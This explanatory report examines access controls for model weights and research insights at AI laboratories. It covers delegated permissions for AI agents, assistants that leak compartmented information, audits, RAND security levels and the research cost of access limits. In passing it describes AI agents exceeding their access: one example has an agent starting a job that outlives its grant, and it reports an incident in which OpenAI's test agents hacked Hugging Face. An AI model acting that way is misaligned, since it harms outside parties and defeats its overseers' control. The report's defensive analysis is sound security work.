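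NERSC's recommended setting lets an agent write only in one working folder but read everything its user can read. This protects scientists' data from accidental changes. An AI laboratory has more reason to worry about reading, because model weights can be stolen without being changed. NERSC's advice for agents that run without approval prompts would suit a laboratory better. NERSC suggests running these agents in a container (a sealed-off environment for a program) with no network access and read-only copies of the files they need.

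Running an agent under the user's account also makes the logs ambiguous. If a researcher's account opens a checkpoint, investigators can't easily tell whether she or the agent opened it. The Kempner Institute's *Using Agentic AI on the Cluster* requires users of Harvard's cluster to connect agents through their Harvard accounts rather than personal ones. This identifies the user to the company that runs the model, but the agent still needs its own identity on the cluster so that the logs can distinguish its actions from the user's.

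### Delegating one task to an agent

Under delegation, the agent has its own identity and receives some of a named person's permissions. For the geometry comparison, its grant might look like this:

```
Agent:          evaluation-agent-31
Acting for:     the researcher
Task:           compare ten checkpoints on geometry problems
Allows:         start up to 10 evaluation jobs and read their scores
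Ends:           when the task closes, or at 17:00
```

The agent should be able to take an action only if both the researcher's permissions and the task's grant allow it. For example, the researcher may be able to read the checkpoint files, but if the task requires only their scores, the agent can't read the files. If the task's grant mistakenly includes another team's dataset, the agent can't read it, because the researcher can't. When she loses a permission or leaves the laboratory, the agent should lose the same access at the same moment.

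The log can then record that evaluation-agent-31 started a job on behalf of the researcher. OAuth, the family of standards behind many access tokens, has a format for this. Its rules for exchanging tokens allow a program to act by impersonation, which makes it indistinguishable from the person, or by delegation, in which case the token can identify both the program and the person.

OpenAI plans to give agents permissions by delegation and wants to do the same for ordinary workloads. It also wants AccessManager to handle the "lifecycles" of agents as well as people, which presumably means creating an agent's identity when its work begins and removing it afterwards.

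The end of a task is harder to define than the end of a working day. If the agent reports when it has finished, its access lasts as long as it keeps working. An outside event, such as the tenth score arriving or the researcher accepting the report, would be a better signal, with a fixed deadline in case neither happens.

A time limit also restricts an agent less than it restricts a person. During an eight-hour grant, a researcher might open 30 files, while an agent that opens one every second could open 28,800. Exposure measured in person-hours would be the same for both, so a laboratory should also limit how many files an agent can open and how much data it can read.

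Agents can pass work to other agents. NERSC advises giving each helper agent a narrow task and only the tools it needs. A helper that reads error messages, for example, doesn't need permission to start jobs. An access system could enforce this by letting an agent pass on only permissions it has, and only until its own grant ends. The log should record the name of every agent in the chain, and of the researcher who started it.

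Without a limit on jobs, an agent could start one that keeps reading data after the agent's own access expires. If evaluation-agent-31 loses access at 17:00 but starts a 30-day training run at 16:55, the job keeps reading data for a month. The laboratory could let agents start short jobs without approval and require a person to approve any job that would run past the task's deadline.

Two-party approval for access to model weights should require two people. If a researcher approves her agent's request, or her agent approves hers, only one person has looked at it. The second approval has to come from another person, who should be able to see when an agent wrote the request.

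### When an internal assistant knows too much

Many companies give their staff an AI assistant that can search internal code and documents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such tools, including coding assistants with broad access to the codebase, might reveal compartmented information to users who are not authorised to see it. They add that security staff at leading AI companies see this as a growing concern.

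The leak can happen without anyone trying to steal anything. Suppose the assistant searches every repository under its own service account. Dr. Chen, who isn't allowed to see the training recipe, asks how other teams choose their data mixture. The assistant's account can read the recipe's compartment, so the assistant finds the recipe and includes the main points in its answer. This resembles the thief's job that ran as math-trainer, except that Dr. Chen has only asked an ordinary question. The repository's log shows that the assistant read a file, which it does thousands of times a day.

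The assistant should therefore search with the permissions of whoever is asking, and check them again for every question. It also shouldn't carry notes from one compartment into a conversation in another. Otherwise, an assistant that helped the recipe's team on Monday could repeat what it learned to Dr. Chen on Tuesday, even if it can no longer open the files.

Checking permissions when a user asks a question doesn't work if the laboratory has trained the assistant on the recipe. The information is then in the assistant's weights, and no access system can hide it there from one user and show it to another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include controls on using algorithmic insights as training data at their second level, well before most of their restrictions on people. At the fourth level, they would ban coding assistants that run outside the laboratory's own systems. A laboratory that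 wanted an assistant to know the recipe in detail could train a separate one for that compartment and let only the people on the compartment's access list use it.

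## Logs, reviews, standards and audits

Suppose a year from now a stranger offers one of the two older checkpoints for sale. Investigators will want to know who could have read it, who did read it, and why. They can find out only if the laboratory recorded each grant of access and what people did with it.

### One grant's record

The researcher's eight-hour grant might leave a record like this:

```
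Grant:         4417
Requester:     the researcher
Reason:        find out why the geometry scores fell
Approver:      a colleague on the mathematics project
Scope:         read two older checkpoints
Start:         09:00
Planned end:   17:00
Actual end:    17:00, expired
Use:           first checkpoint read at 09:20, second at 13:10
```

The access system can fill in every line except the last, because her use of the files appears only in the storage service's log. The laboratory has to connect the two records, which it can do by attaching the grant number to every credential it issues under the grant. Otherwise a reviewer has to match names and times, which doesn't work when a job reads the file as math-trainer and several people have jobs running.

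The planned and actual ends of access can differ, for example when a deleted key keeps working. If the storage log shows a successful read at 17:20, her access outlasted the grant. A refused read at that time is evidence that the expiry worked, which is one reason to log refusals. The last line also helps to judge whether the grant was the right length. If she had finished with the second checkpoint by 14:00, she didn't need the last three hours of access.

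A thief with administrator rights may try to erase the evidence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels for insights, and at the fourth they recommend writing security logs and access records to media that nobody can overwrite. A cheaper option is to send the logs to a separate store, where the access system can add entries but its administrators can't edit them. Neither helps if the thief turns off logging first, so an alarm should go off when a log unexpectedly stops receiving entries.

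### Finding access that nobody needs

A reviewer can find unused grants by matching the list of grants against the storage log. An unused eight-hour grant isn't much of a problem, and the researcher may have been ill that day. An unused 60-day grant leaves the file open to the researcher's account for 1,440 hours for no benefit. If many people request short grants and then don't use them, approval may be so slow that they request access before they know they need it. The laboratory should then speed up approval, because telling people to request less would only make them wait when they do need access.

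Repeated renewals are harder to spot because each one looks like a new, short grant. Someone who gets twelve 30-day grants in a row has had access for 360 days, but the list shows twelve ordinary entries. The reviewer can combine one person's grants for the same resource when the gaps between them are shorter than, say, three days, and then sort the results by total length. Some of the people at the top of that list will use the weights every day, but the others effectively have standing access without using it daily.

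Permissions created outside the access system don't appear in its records. An administrator might add a colleague directly to a bucket's policy during a rushed repair and forget about it, leaving a permission that never expires. To find these permissions, the reviewer exports the storage service's list of every identity that can read the weights and crosses off those with a current grant in the access system. If the list has 64 identities and 51 have grants, the reviewer needs to find out why the other 13 have access. Some may be programs that are older than the access system. Each should get an owner and an end date, or lose its access.

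The export must include indirect access. An engineer who can start jobs as math-trainer belongs on the list, even though the bucket's policy doesn't name him. The export also shows only the access people have when it's made. An administrator who gives himself access for an hour between quarterly exports won't appear in them, so the laboratory should also log every change to a policy or group and look for changes that match no request. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include a similar check at their third level, where the laboratory regularly compares each compartment's list of members with the computer and door permissions people actually have.

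These comparisons don't catch someone who misuses a properly approved grant. To detect such misuse, the third level includes software that learns how each person usually behaves and flags large deviations, and an alert when someone repeatedly copies material from several compartments into one place. At the fourth level, people in powerful roles must take holidays and rotate their duties, so that a colleague does their job for a while and may notice something odd. Copies of critical data also carry markers unique to each user or team. If 12 people opened a document that later leaks, the marker could identify whose copy it was, which the log alone can't do.

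Unusual behaviour is often innocent, however, because researchers' work changes all the time. Anthropic also uses honeypots, which are decoys that no one has a reason to open. A laboratory could put a fake checkpoint with a tempting name beside the real ones. A researcher might still open it by mistake, but the security team would have far fewer alerts to investigate than if it checked every unusual read of a real checkpoint.

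### Measuring how much access is left

To tell whether its access system is working, a laboratory needs a few numbers it can compare from month to month. In a hypothetical 30-day month, ten engineers have standing access to the weights, and researchers receive 200 eight-hour grants but never use 60 of them.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standing share of permissions | 10 of 210 | 5% |
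| Standing share of exposure | 7,200 of 8,800 person-hours | 82% |
| Median length of all permissions | Middle value of the 210 | 8 hours |
| Grants never used | 60 of 200 | 30% |

The first two rows describe the same access. The ten engineers with standing access account for most of the hours in which someone could reach the weights, even though counting permissions makes it look as if the laboratory has almost got rid of standing access. Exposure is therefore the better measure for deciding what to fix. Halving the length of every researcher's grant would remove 800 person-hours, while moving five of the engineers to 20 eight-hour grants a month each would remove 2,800.

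The median is also misleading here, because it would still be eight hours if the laboratory gave 50 more people permanent access. A laboratory should report its longest permissions too, counting each permission and its renewals as one. If managers reward short permissions without counting renewals this way, someone will probably write a script that renews them automatically.

The share of access grants that people never use is more useful for finding roles whose access could be narrower or shorter than as a target. It shouldn't necessarily fall to zero, because an on-call engineer may need access ready for a fault that doesn't happen. People can also lower the figure by opening each file once.

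A laboratory could also measure the delay between a grant's planned end and its last successful use. Most grants will not show whether access ended on time, because people stop work before the deadline, so the security team should test this by letting a grant expire and then trying to use it.

Anthropic's 2025 report gives no such figures for its own controls. It does state that 5.2% of employees worked in security and closely related roles, just inside the 5–10% that the company's standard anticipated. That share doesn't measure access controls, since a laboratory could double its security staff and leave standing access unchanged.

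### Exceptions and bypasses

Some work can't be done within the usual access rules. For example, an old backup program might be unable to renew its own tokens, so it stops every hour unless it has a permanent key. The laboratory could rewrite the program, but it needs backups in the meantime. OpenAI wrote in a 2024 account of its research infrastructure that exceptions are sometimes vital, provided other controls compensate for them.

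An exception is a recorded decision not to apply a rule to a particular person or program. The entry for the backup program might look like this:

```
Rule:          storage credentials expire within an hour
Exempt:        the backup program on the old cluster
Reason:        the program cannot renew its tokens
Compensation:  the key works only from the backup server, and only for
               reading; any read outside the nightly backup raises an alert
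Owner:         the head of storage
Ends:          30 November
```

A compensating control should reduce the risk that the exception creates. A permanent key is dangerous because a thief can copy it and use it months later from somewhere else. Restricting the key to one server makes this much harder. Extra security training for the storage team might be worthwhile for other reasons, but it wouldn't stop a thief who already had the key. The exception's end date matters too, because without it nobody has to rewrite the program that uses the key.

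A bypass is an unapproved way around a control, such as an old server that accepts logins without checking for a grant. The security team can count exceptions from its register, but it has to search for bypasses. The comparison with the storage service's list will reveal some of them, and testers authorized to attack the system may find more. In 2025, Anthropic planned to reduce both exceptions and bypasses and to improve its metrics for how promptly it resolves exceptions.

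The number of open exceptions depends on how quickly people create them and how long each one lasts. On average:

```
open exceptions = new exceptions per month × average duration in months
```

If the laboratory grants ten exceptions a month and each lasts six months, about 60 are open at any time. If exceptions last a year because teams take that long to fix the underlying problem, the number rises to 120, even though approvers are no more lenient. Refusing exceptions and fixing old programs both reduce the total, but only fixing the programs helps the people who needed the exceptions.

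The security team should track the age of open exceptions as well as their number. If it cut 60 exceptions to 40 by closing the 20 newest and easiest, the average age of open exceptions would rise. The oldest may well be the most dangerous, since the people who understood their compensating controls could have left.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow fewer exceptions as the level rises. At the third level, a laboratory bans USB drives from systems that handle insights but can allow closely monitored exceptions. At the fourth, anyone moving sensitive data to an unapproved place needs an explicit exemption, which the system logs. At the fifth, the strict limits on operations stay in force even when systems are down. An engineer could then lose a training run to a storage fault because nobody is allowed to grant the access needed to fix it.

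### What RAND asks for

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls for meeting the third level of RAND's security scale for model weights. The controls are meant to protect weights against organised cybercrime and insiders, and they address 31 kinds of attack that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND designed them for a laboratory to introduce in stages over six to 12 months.

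RAND adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is a general catalogue for any organisation's information systems, and 147 of its entries concern access control. NIST also sorts controls into baselines for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact. The account controls most relevant to a researcher's grant fall into different baselines:

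| Control | Lowest baseline that includes it |
|---|---|
| Managing accounts | Low |
| Managing temporary and emergency accounts automatically | Moderate |
| Logging out inactive users | Moderate |
| Monitoring accounts for atypical use | High |
| Changing privileges dynamically | None |

Changing privileges dynamically is probably the closest of these to just-in-time access, and an organisation could meet even the high baseline without it. The baselines would require a laboratory to manage temporary accounts, but a researcher usually has a permanent account that needs temporary permissions. A laboratory that wants a researcher's access to weights to expire therefore has to choose controls beyond the baseline. NIST is also adapting its catalogue to AI. In an outline for predictive systems, NIST (2026) assumed that an organisation already meets the moderate baseline, and asked for comments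 on that assumption.

Broad wording can also hide the difference between narrow and temporary access. In a table of security controls, RAND recommends encrypting weights, restricting them to authorised staff, and using controls based on roles and privileges. A laboratory could do all of this and still give every authorised researcher standing access.

The scale for insights is more specific about time limits. At its third level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend just-in-time privileged access. This access must end automatically on every relevant system, and all use of it must be logged for review. A laboratory can buy a dedicated product or build an equivalent.

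But this measure covers only administrative access to the systems that hold insights. The engineer who maintains the server that holds the training recipe would get permissions that expire. A researcher who reads the recipe every day could stay on the compartment's list for as long as her work requires, without making a new request each morning. The distinction is reasonable for ideas, because the researcher will remember them anyway, while the engineer can often reach every compartment on the server. But a laboratory can't cite the third level as a recommendation for an eight-hour limit on everything its researchers read.

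Dual-person access appears at the fourth level, where nobody can open the most sensitive insights alone. In 2025, Anthropic already required a second person to authorise access to weights, under a standard meant to protect against less capable attackers than the fourth level covers. Requiring a second approval is much less disruptive for weights than for a document that a team edits all day, because weights are stored in a few places and most work doesn't involve opening the file.

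### How RAND chose the levels for insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts which measures belong at which level. They held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, with ten people attending and ten more contributing separately, and conducted eight 45-minute interviews. Before the workshop, participants rated how feasible each kind of attack would be for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states, and how well various defences would work.

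The researchers then calculated "gap scores" by comparing the attackers' estimated abilities with the estimated strength of the defences. When a large gap suggested that a level was too weak or too strong, they adjusted it. Afterwards they asked participants and people from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to look for mistakes and missing measures.

This is a sensible way to draw up a list when laboratories share little data about attacks, because experts who have broken into companies or defended them know about weaknesses that wouldn't appear in published research. The participants mostly agreed about the first two levels. They disagreed about whether the stricter measures are worth the lost productivity, and about expensive physical protections, which people with intelligence backgrounds tended to consider essential and some cybersecurity specialists doubted.

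Nobody tested the levels by attacking one laboratory with just-in-time access and another without it, so the experts' ratings don't show how much moving to the third level would reduce the risk of theft. The group's composition may also have influenced the results. The list of participants' expertise has four people in security engineering and four in security leadership, but only one in AI research and one in AI safety. A panel of researchers might have placed some measures a level higher.

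Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the benchmarks as estimated minimum requirements and don't claim they form a complete standard. A laboratory that lacks a measure at its chosen level should ask whether another measure serves the same purpose. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have published a first revision of a standard for protecting AI data centres against the most capable attackers, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They want such standards to be easy to update and to reduce researchers' productivity as little as possible.

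### What Anthropic's policy requires

Laboratories can also set their own rules. Anthropic released its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and keeps a public history of the changes. The policy commits the company to stronger protections as its models become more capable. In October 2024, Anthropic published what it called non-binding plans for protecting model weights. It planned to grant "temporary access and only via the smallest set of necessary permissions," remove persistent, high-privilege access, monitor access to weights, and give researchers convenient tools that don't give them direct access to the weights.

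The ASL-3 standard itself was less specific. As Anthropic quoted it in 2025, it required the company to be highly protected against most attempts to steal weights, but excluded sophisticated insiders from that requirement. It expected the defences to include "weight access minimization and monitoring", but didn't set a maximum length for a grant or require a second approver. Anthropic could therefore have changed its two-party control without changing the standard, as long as it could still argue that the weights were highly protected. This flexibility is useful when a better control becomes available, but it also makes it hard for an outsider to say that the company has broken its own rule.

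Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Version 3.0, from February 2026, introduced roadmaps with detailed safety goals and "Risk Reports" covering its deployed models. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, has been able to request an outside review of these reports, and it must approve the reviewers. Employees can report possible breaches of the policy or, under a change announced in March, ask about them informally. A reviewer of a Risk Report won't necessarily examine the access logs, so someone who wants to know whether researchers' access really expires needs to ask for those logs.

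### What the law requires

Governments have so far mostly told developers to explain their security and let them decide how access should work. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025 and enforced by the state's attorney general, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. A developer could comply without setting an expiry date for anyone's access if the framework described some other protection.

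The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office oversees their compliance. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote an example safety and security framework based mainly on the code. A company could use it as a starting point, although METR warns that it may not fully meet the code's requirements.

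A regulator could instead adopt a detailed list such as RAND's and punish laboratories that don't follow it. RAND has studied this approach in the nuclear, chemical and healthcare industries, and concluded that leadership is one of four elements critical to getting organisations to comply and improve their security. Compliance with a fixed list would be easier to check than a promise of high protection, but the list could oblige laboratories to keep a control after attackers had found a way around it.

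Laboratories are currently difficult to compare from the outside. Thiergart noted that none publicly states its level on RAND's scale. She thought a few might have begun work on SL4, but that some were at a much lower level than the rest.

### What an auditor can find

Anthropic held several security certifications by May 2025, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type 2, both of which required audits. In a SOC 2 Type 2 audit, an outside firm checks whether a company's controls worked over a period of months, which is more useful than checking only whether they exist. Outside auditors also reviewed Anthropic's early designs for its ASL-3 controls and suggested improvements. The public can't learn from these certifications and reviews, for example, how often researchers got access without a second person's approval.

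An auditor could draw 40 access grants at random and ask for the evidence behind each one. If 5% of the laboratory's grants lacked a second approval, the sample would have about an 87% chance of including at least one of them. If only one grant in 1,000 lacked an approval, the chance would be about 4%. Software can check every grant for a missing approval, so the auditor might do better to test the software, for example by trying to open a grant without a second person's approval.

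Checking every grant would still miss permissions created outside the access system, so the auditor needs a list of identities with access directly from the storage service rather than from the team that runs the access system. The auditor needs the same list for copies of the weights on a partner's servers. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to keep audit logs and control access, so an auditor should ask to see the partners' records.

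## What the limits cost research, and how the cost is reduced

The researcher who wanted two older checkpoints one evening got them at nine the next morning, when a colleague approved her request. An auditor would find nothing wrong with the record, because the grant was narrow, a second person approved it, and it ended on time. But nobody recorded that she lost an evening's work while waiting.

### Where the time goes

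Before a researcher could request the checkpoints, she had to find out which role gave access to them and who could approve it. She then waited for approval, and by morning she was thinking about something else and had to spend time working out what she had meant to check. If a grant or token expires before a job finishes, the job can fail, and its accelerators (AI chips) may sit idle until somebody notices.

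Approvers lose time too. They often know the data or the model best, so an hour of their time may be worth more to the laboratory than an hour of the requester's.

The least visible effect of the limits is that some ideas are never tried. A researcher who doesn't know that another team has solved half of her problem won't request access to its work, so no refusal is logged and the laboratory can't measure the loss from its access records. This could well be the greatest harm the limits do to research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that AI researchers often need to combine insights from several areas. At the fifth of their levels for insights, nobody is allowed to belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, which makes such combinations very difficult. OpenAI's information tents caused a milder version of the same problem.

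### 900 requests a week

Time spent waiting for approval is easier to measure than some other effects of access limits. In a hypothetical laboratory, 300 researchers each make three requests a week and wait 40 minutes for each one, which adds up to 900 requests and 600 hours of waiting a week. If fixed rules approve 80% of the requests in one minute each, those 720 requests take 12 hours. The other 180 still take 40 minutes each, or 120 hours, so total waiting falls to 132 hours a week.

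The laboratory hasn't lost 600 hours of work, however, because a researcher waiting for a dataset can read a paper, fix a bug or have lunch. But the interruption can lose her more time than the wait itself, because she then has to remember where she was. Suppose researchers make good use of three quarters of any 40-minute wait, but need ten minutes to get back into the task. They lose all of a one-minute wait, which is too short to use for anything else, but they can resume the task immediately. Approvers spend five minutes on each request.

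| Hours a week | People approve everything | Rules approve 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 600 | 132 |
| Research time lost | 300 | 72 |
| Approvers' time | 75 | 15 |

If everyone works 40 hours a week, the lost research time falls from 2.5% of the total to 0.6%.

These savings depend on which requests the rules cover. Suppose that 810 of the 900 requests take five minutes, while the other 90 go to an approver who has left for the day and take nearly six hours. The average is still 40 minutes. If the rules approve 720 of the quick requests, total waiting falls only from 600 hours to 552, and the 90 slow requests take as long as before. A laboratory should therefore find out why its slowest requests are slow before it automates the quick ones.

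### One stalled job

A delay can cost far more when it idles machines than when it idles a researcher. If a training job on 512 accelerators loses access to its data for two hours, it wastes 1,024 accelerator-hours, or about $3,100 at an assumed price of $3 an hour. A researcher paid $150 an hour who did no work for those two hours would cost $300.

If the job crashes when it loses access, it also has to repeat all the work since its last checkpoint. With a checkpoint every four hours, it repeats two hours of work on average, which uses another 1,024 accelerator-hours. The cluster can reduce the waste by running another job on the idle machines, but only if a suitable job is ready and the stalled one has released them.

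A laboratory that counts only waiting time would miss most of this. One such stall each week would add two hours to the 600 in the example, too few for anyone to notice.

### Borrowed logins at a multinational company

Most of the detailed evidence on how people respond to slow access comes from ordinary companies. Angela Sasse, a security researcher at University College London, worked on several of the main studies. *The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) drew on interviews with 17 employees at two companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. It concluded that people weigh the burden of complying against the benefit, and that a company should manage employees' willingness to comply as it would a financial budget.

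An access system may use up the same limited patience that researchers have for every other security rule. A researcher who has to justify opening a job log, sign in again after lunch and repeat her annual training may have little patience left for the rule against copying weights. Seventeen interviews suggest this idea, but they can't measure how much patience researchers have or how much of it each request uses.

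*How Users Bypass Access Control* (Bartsch and Sasse, 2012) is a study of access based on interviews with 118 people at one multinational company. It found that access problems harmed productivity and security, and traced many of them to the procedures for changing permissions. *Broadening the Scope of Security Usability from the Individual to the Organizational* (Bartsch, 2012) gives more detail on what appears to be the same study. Of the 118 people, 75 brought up a problem with access. Bartsch counted 40 mentions of permissions that were too tight, often for websites, and 16 of permissions that were too broad.

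The interviews contained 58 mentions of people getting round the controls. Sharing a password was the most common method, with 21 mentions, followed by sending a file by email or on a disc, with 12. People complained about the effort of requesting a change (15 mentions) and the time it took (14). Some didn't know where to begin, and one employee recalled the difficulty of "knowing who you go to, ask for what".

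*Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) also analysed 118 interviews at a multinational. They were probably the same interviews, so the two analyses shouldn't count as independent evidence. Thirty-eight people said that slow IT support or slow access procedures sometimes forced them to find their own solutions, and 13 described colleagues using each other's accounts. One new team member waited about four months for his own access, using other people's logins in the meantime, and got it when he was about to leave.

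Of these 118 employees, 108 said they took active steps to protect sensitive information. Kirlappos and colleagues use the term "shadow security" for the precautions people devise themselves when they think the official ones are unworkable. For example, one employee copied files with an unencrypted memory stick because it was quicker, then deleted them from the stick.

The company recruited its interviewees through a staff newsletter, and they received the equivalent of $40 each. People with a grievance may have been more likely to volunteer, while others may have kept quiet about breaking rules. Bartsch therefore doesn't treat the counts as representative. The interviews are at least 14 years old, and none of the three studies measured how many hours people lost or whether a workaround led to a theft. Still, the studies show fairly convincingly that conscientious people will share credentials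 when the proper route takes too long.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners about permission requests from AI agents. Only 47.7% believed they read the requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The real share who had become less careful is probably higher, since few people like to admit it. But 76.6% said they paid more attention to requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. This suggests that approvers ration their attention sensibly up to a point, although the results are self-reported.

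### Copies and permanent grants

Someone who borrows a colleague's login defeats several controls. The approver judged the colleague's reason for access, not the borrower's. The log attributes the borrower's actions to the colleague. When the borrower leaves, closing their own account doesn't end their access. An employee quoted by Kirlappos and colleagues said that five or six people who had left the business or moved elsewhere in it still had a password.

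Hardware keys make a borrowed password much less useful at an AI laboratory. But Bartsch's interviewees also asked coworkers to do tasks for them, used computers where a colleague was already logged in, and moved documents to folders that more people could open. A researcher in a hurry could use any of these methods to access or share a checkpoint.

In the earlier example, 200 researchers with eight-hour grants had a total exposure of 32,000 person-hours a year. Suppose one researcher copies a checkpoint into a project folder so that a colleague doesn't have to wait for approval. If 40 people can open the folder and nobody deletes the copy for a year, it adds 350,400 person-hours, about 11 times the exposure from the official grants, even though every grant still expires on time.

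Delays also lead people to ask for the longest access period available, renew it whether or not they need it, and keep old permissions in case they become useful. Some teams at Bartsch's company prepared spare accounts for temporary staff who hadn't arrived yet. A few people who keep access they don't need can account for most of a laboratory's exposure, as the ten engineers with standing access did.

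A stricter rule can therefore leave a laboratory less secure than a looser one that people follow. Bartsch and Sasse recommend treating password sharing as a sign of a problem with the access procedure. A laboratory that finds a stray copy of a checkpoint should delete it and also find out how long the person who made it had been waiting for access.

### What laboratories report about the cost

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the first two of their levels for insights to place little burden on daily work. They expect the third, which includes just-in-time access for administrators, to begin to impose noticeable constraints. The experts they consulted largely agreed that strong security was both needed and expensive, but disagreed over whether it was worth the cost for a particular organisation.

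In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, states that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running on research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then checked the affected workloads one at a time to decide which could resume. A significant number were still paused on 18 August. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said of the time the remaining work would take, "that's how long people are unable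 to proceed with their workloads".

OpenAI reduced standing privileges as part of a programme that also isolated workloads from each other and from the internet, tested the new boundaries and added monitoring. It estimated that the monitoring alone used computing power equal to about 20% of the model use it covered. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks. The company gave no separate figure for access controls, which may have accounted for only a small part of the delay.

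Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued throughout the pause. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The wider effort also took staff time, and OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a company-wide security sprint involving more than 250 people. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledged that its newer safety requirements were slowing model releases, though these requirements also cover much more than researchers' access.

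Some of August's delay probably came from changing so much at once while experiments were running. A laboratory that builds expiry into a new cluster doesn't have to stop anyone's work to add it later.

### Speed and security at OpenAI

In November 2026, Reuters published an investigation, carried by NDTV, into years of security warnings from OpenAI's staff. Five people familiar with the matter said employees had raised concerns with top executives and the board, in some cases before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with competitors.

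One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository. Anyone with access could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository was dense and complicated, which may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search through it. Hacktron AI, a security company, said its researchers had reached the repository in July after breaking into several employees' ChatGPT accounts with the help of an AI model.

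OpenAI disputes some of these claims. It told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one doesn't contain model weights or other critical details of its models. It also said it invests heavily in security and now reviews its internal tools regularly. Three people had said it previously failed to do such reviews. One source said an executive had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August. Most of the critics are anonymous, and outsiders can't check either side's account of who could read what.

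A shared repository helps research because an engineer can find a colleague's code, reuse it and fix its bugs without asking anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open culture, partly to attract researchers who are used to discussing their work freely.

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, argued publicly that because of competition, AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". According to the Greek news site enikos.gr, The New York Times reported in September that two employees had warned by email that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its most advanced models closely enough during the tests that preceded the Hugging Face attack. The employees said executives replied that testing had to go as fast as possible to meet the release schedule.

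DePue's argument is strongest when security is slow and theft is unlikely. Suppose that progress is proportional to the hours researchers work, and that a theft would give a competitor six months of progress. The invented laboratory where a person must approve every request loses 2.5% of its research time, which puts it about nine days behind after a year. To be worth that delay, the limits would have to cut the yearly chance of such a theft by five percentage points. If automatic approval cuts the loss to 0.6%, the delay is about two days and the required reduction is only 1.2 points.

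Nobody knows the true figures, and the calculation leaves out the harm a stolen model could do to everyone else. But it shows why the case for requiring approvals depends partly on how quickly they are granted. Managers may favour speed partly because they notice a week's delay straight away but may never find out about a theft.

### Shortening the wait

Automatic approval handles the simplest requests. A laboratory could cover many of the others by approving a bundle of permissions when a project begins. The project's leader lists the datasets, logs and evaluation results the team will need, each owner approves their part once, and everyone who joins gets the bundle on their first day. Their access ends when they leave or the project ends. If bundles replaced 60 of the 180 requests that still need a person's approval in the invented laboratory, total waiting would fall from 132 hours a week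 to 92.

Under this arrangement, a new team member wouldn't have to borrow logins for four months. But leaders will be tempted to include anything that might be useful, which would turn the bundle into the broad role it was meant to replace. After a month, each owner should remove the items the team hasn't opened. The bundle should also leave out access to the most sensitive weights, which can still require a separate request. A bundle also can't cover needs that nobody foresaw, such as the mathematics researcher's that evening.

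Early renewal prevents gaps in ongoing work, but the warning has to allow for the time approval takes. If a grant ends at 17:00 and the system warns its holder at 16:30, a 40-minute wait for a second person's approval leaves her locked out for ten minutes. A warning at 15:30 would avoid this. Before a job starts, the cluster should check that the grant lasts beyond the expected end of the run, with some time added for crashes. The researcher can then spend a minute dealing with a mismatch before the run, rather than lose a thousand accelerator-hours when the grant ends overnight.

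A rota of approvers helps when a request's usual approver is busy. Suppose each approver can answer promptly 60% of the time, independently of the others. With two on duty, at least one is available 84% of the time, and with three, about 94%. Letting all 50 qualified colleagues approve would be faster still, but a thief could then use any one of 50 accounts to approve a request. If the system accepts approvals only from people on duty, the laboratory can share the work among many colleagues while only a few accounts can approve requests at any moment, though a thief could still wait until a stolen account is on duty.

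Researchers could do some work without requesting access if the laboratory set up an open area with small models, public data and synthetic data (artificial examples made to resemble the real ones). They could try almost anything there, including debugging, learning the tools and testing whether an idea is worth pursuing, but they would still need access to a particular large model to study questions about it, such as why its geometry got worse. The open area also needs some protection, because a technique that researchers discover on a small model may be just as valuable on a large one. They would need to move a promising result into a compartment before it spreads widely within the company.

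Another remedy, supported by field evidence, is to let the team that owns a resource decide on access without a central office. Bartsch compared two ways of sharing files at the multinational. To get access to a traditional shared folder, employees filled in forms, and both their line manager and the person responsible for the folder had to approve the request. To get access to a SharePoint site, which a team ran itself, an employee clicked a link that emailed a local decision-maker.

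| Mentions in interviews | Shared folders (central) | SharePoint (local) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow changes | 7 | 2 |
| Getting round the controls | 13 | 8 |
| All problems and effects linked to procedures | 59 | 29 |
| All problems and effects linked to decisions | 9 | 23 |

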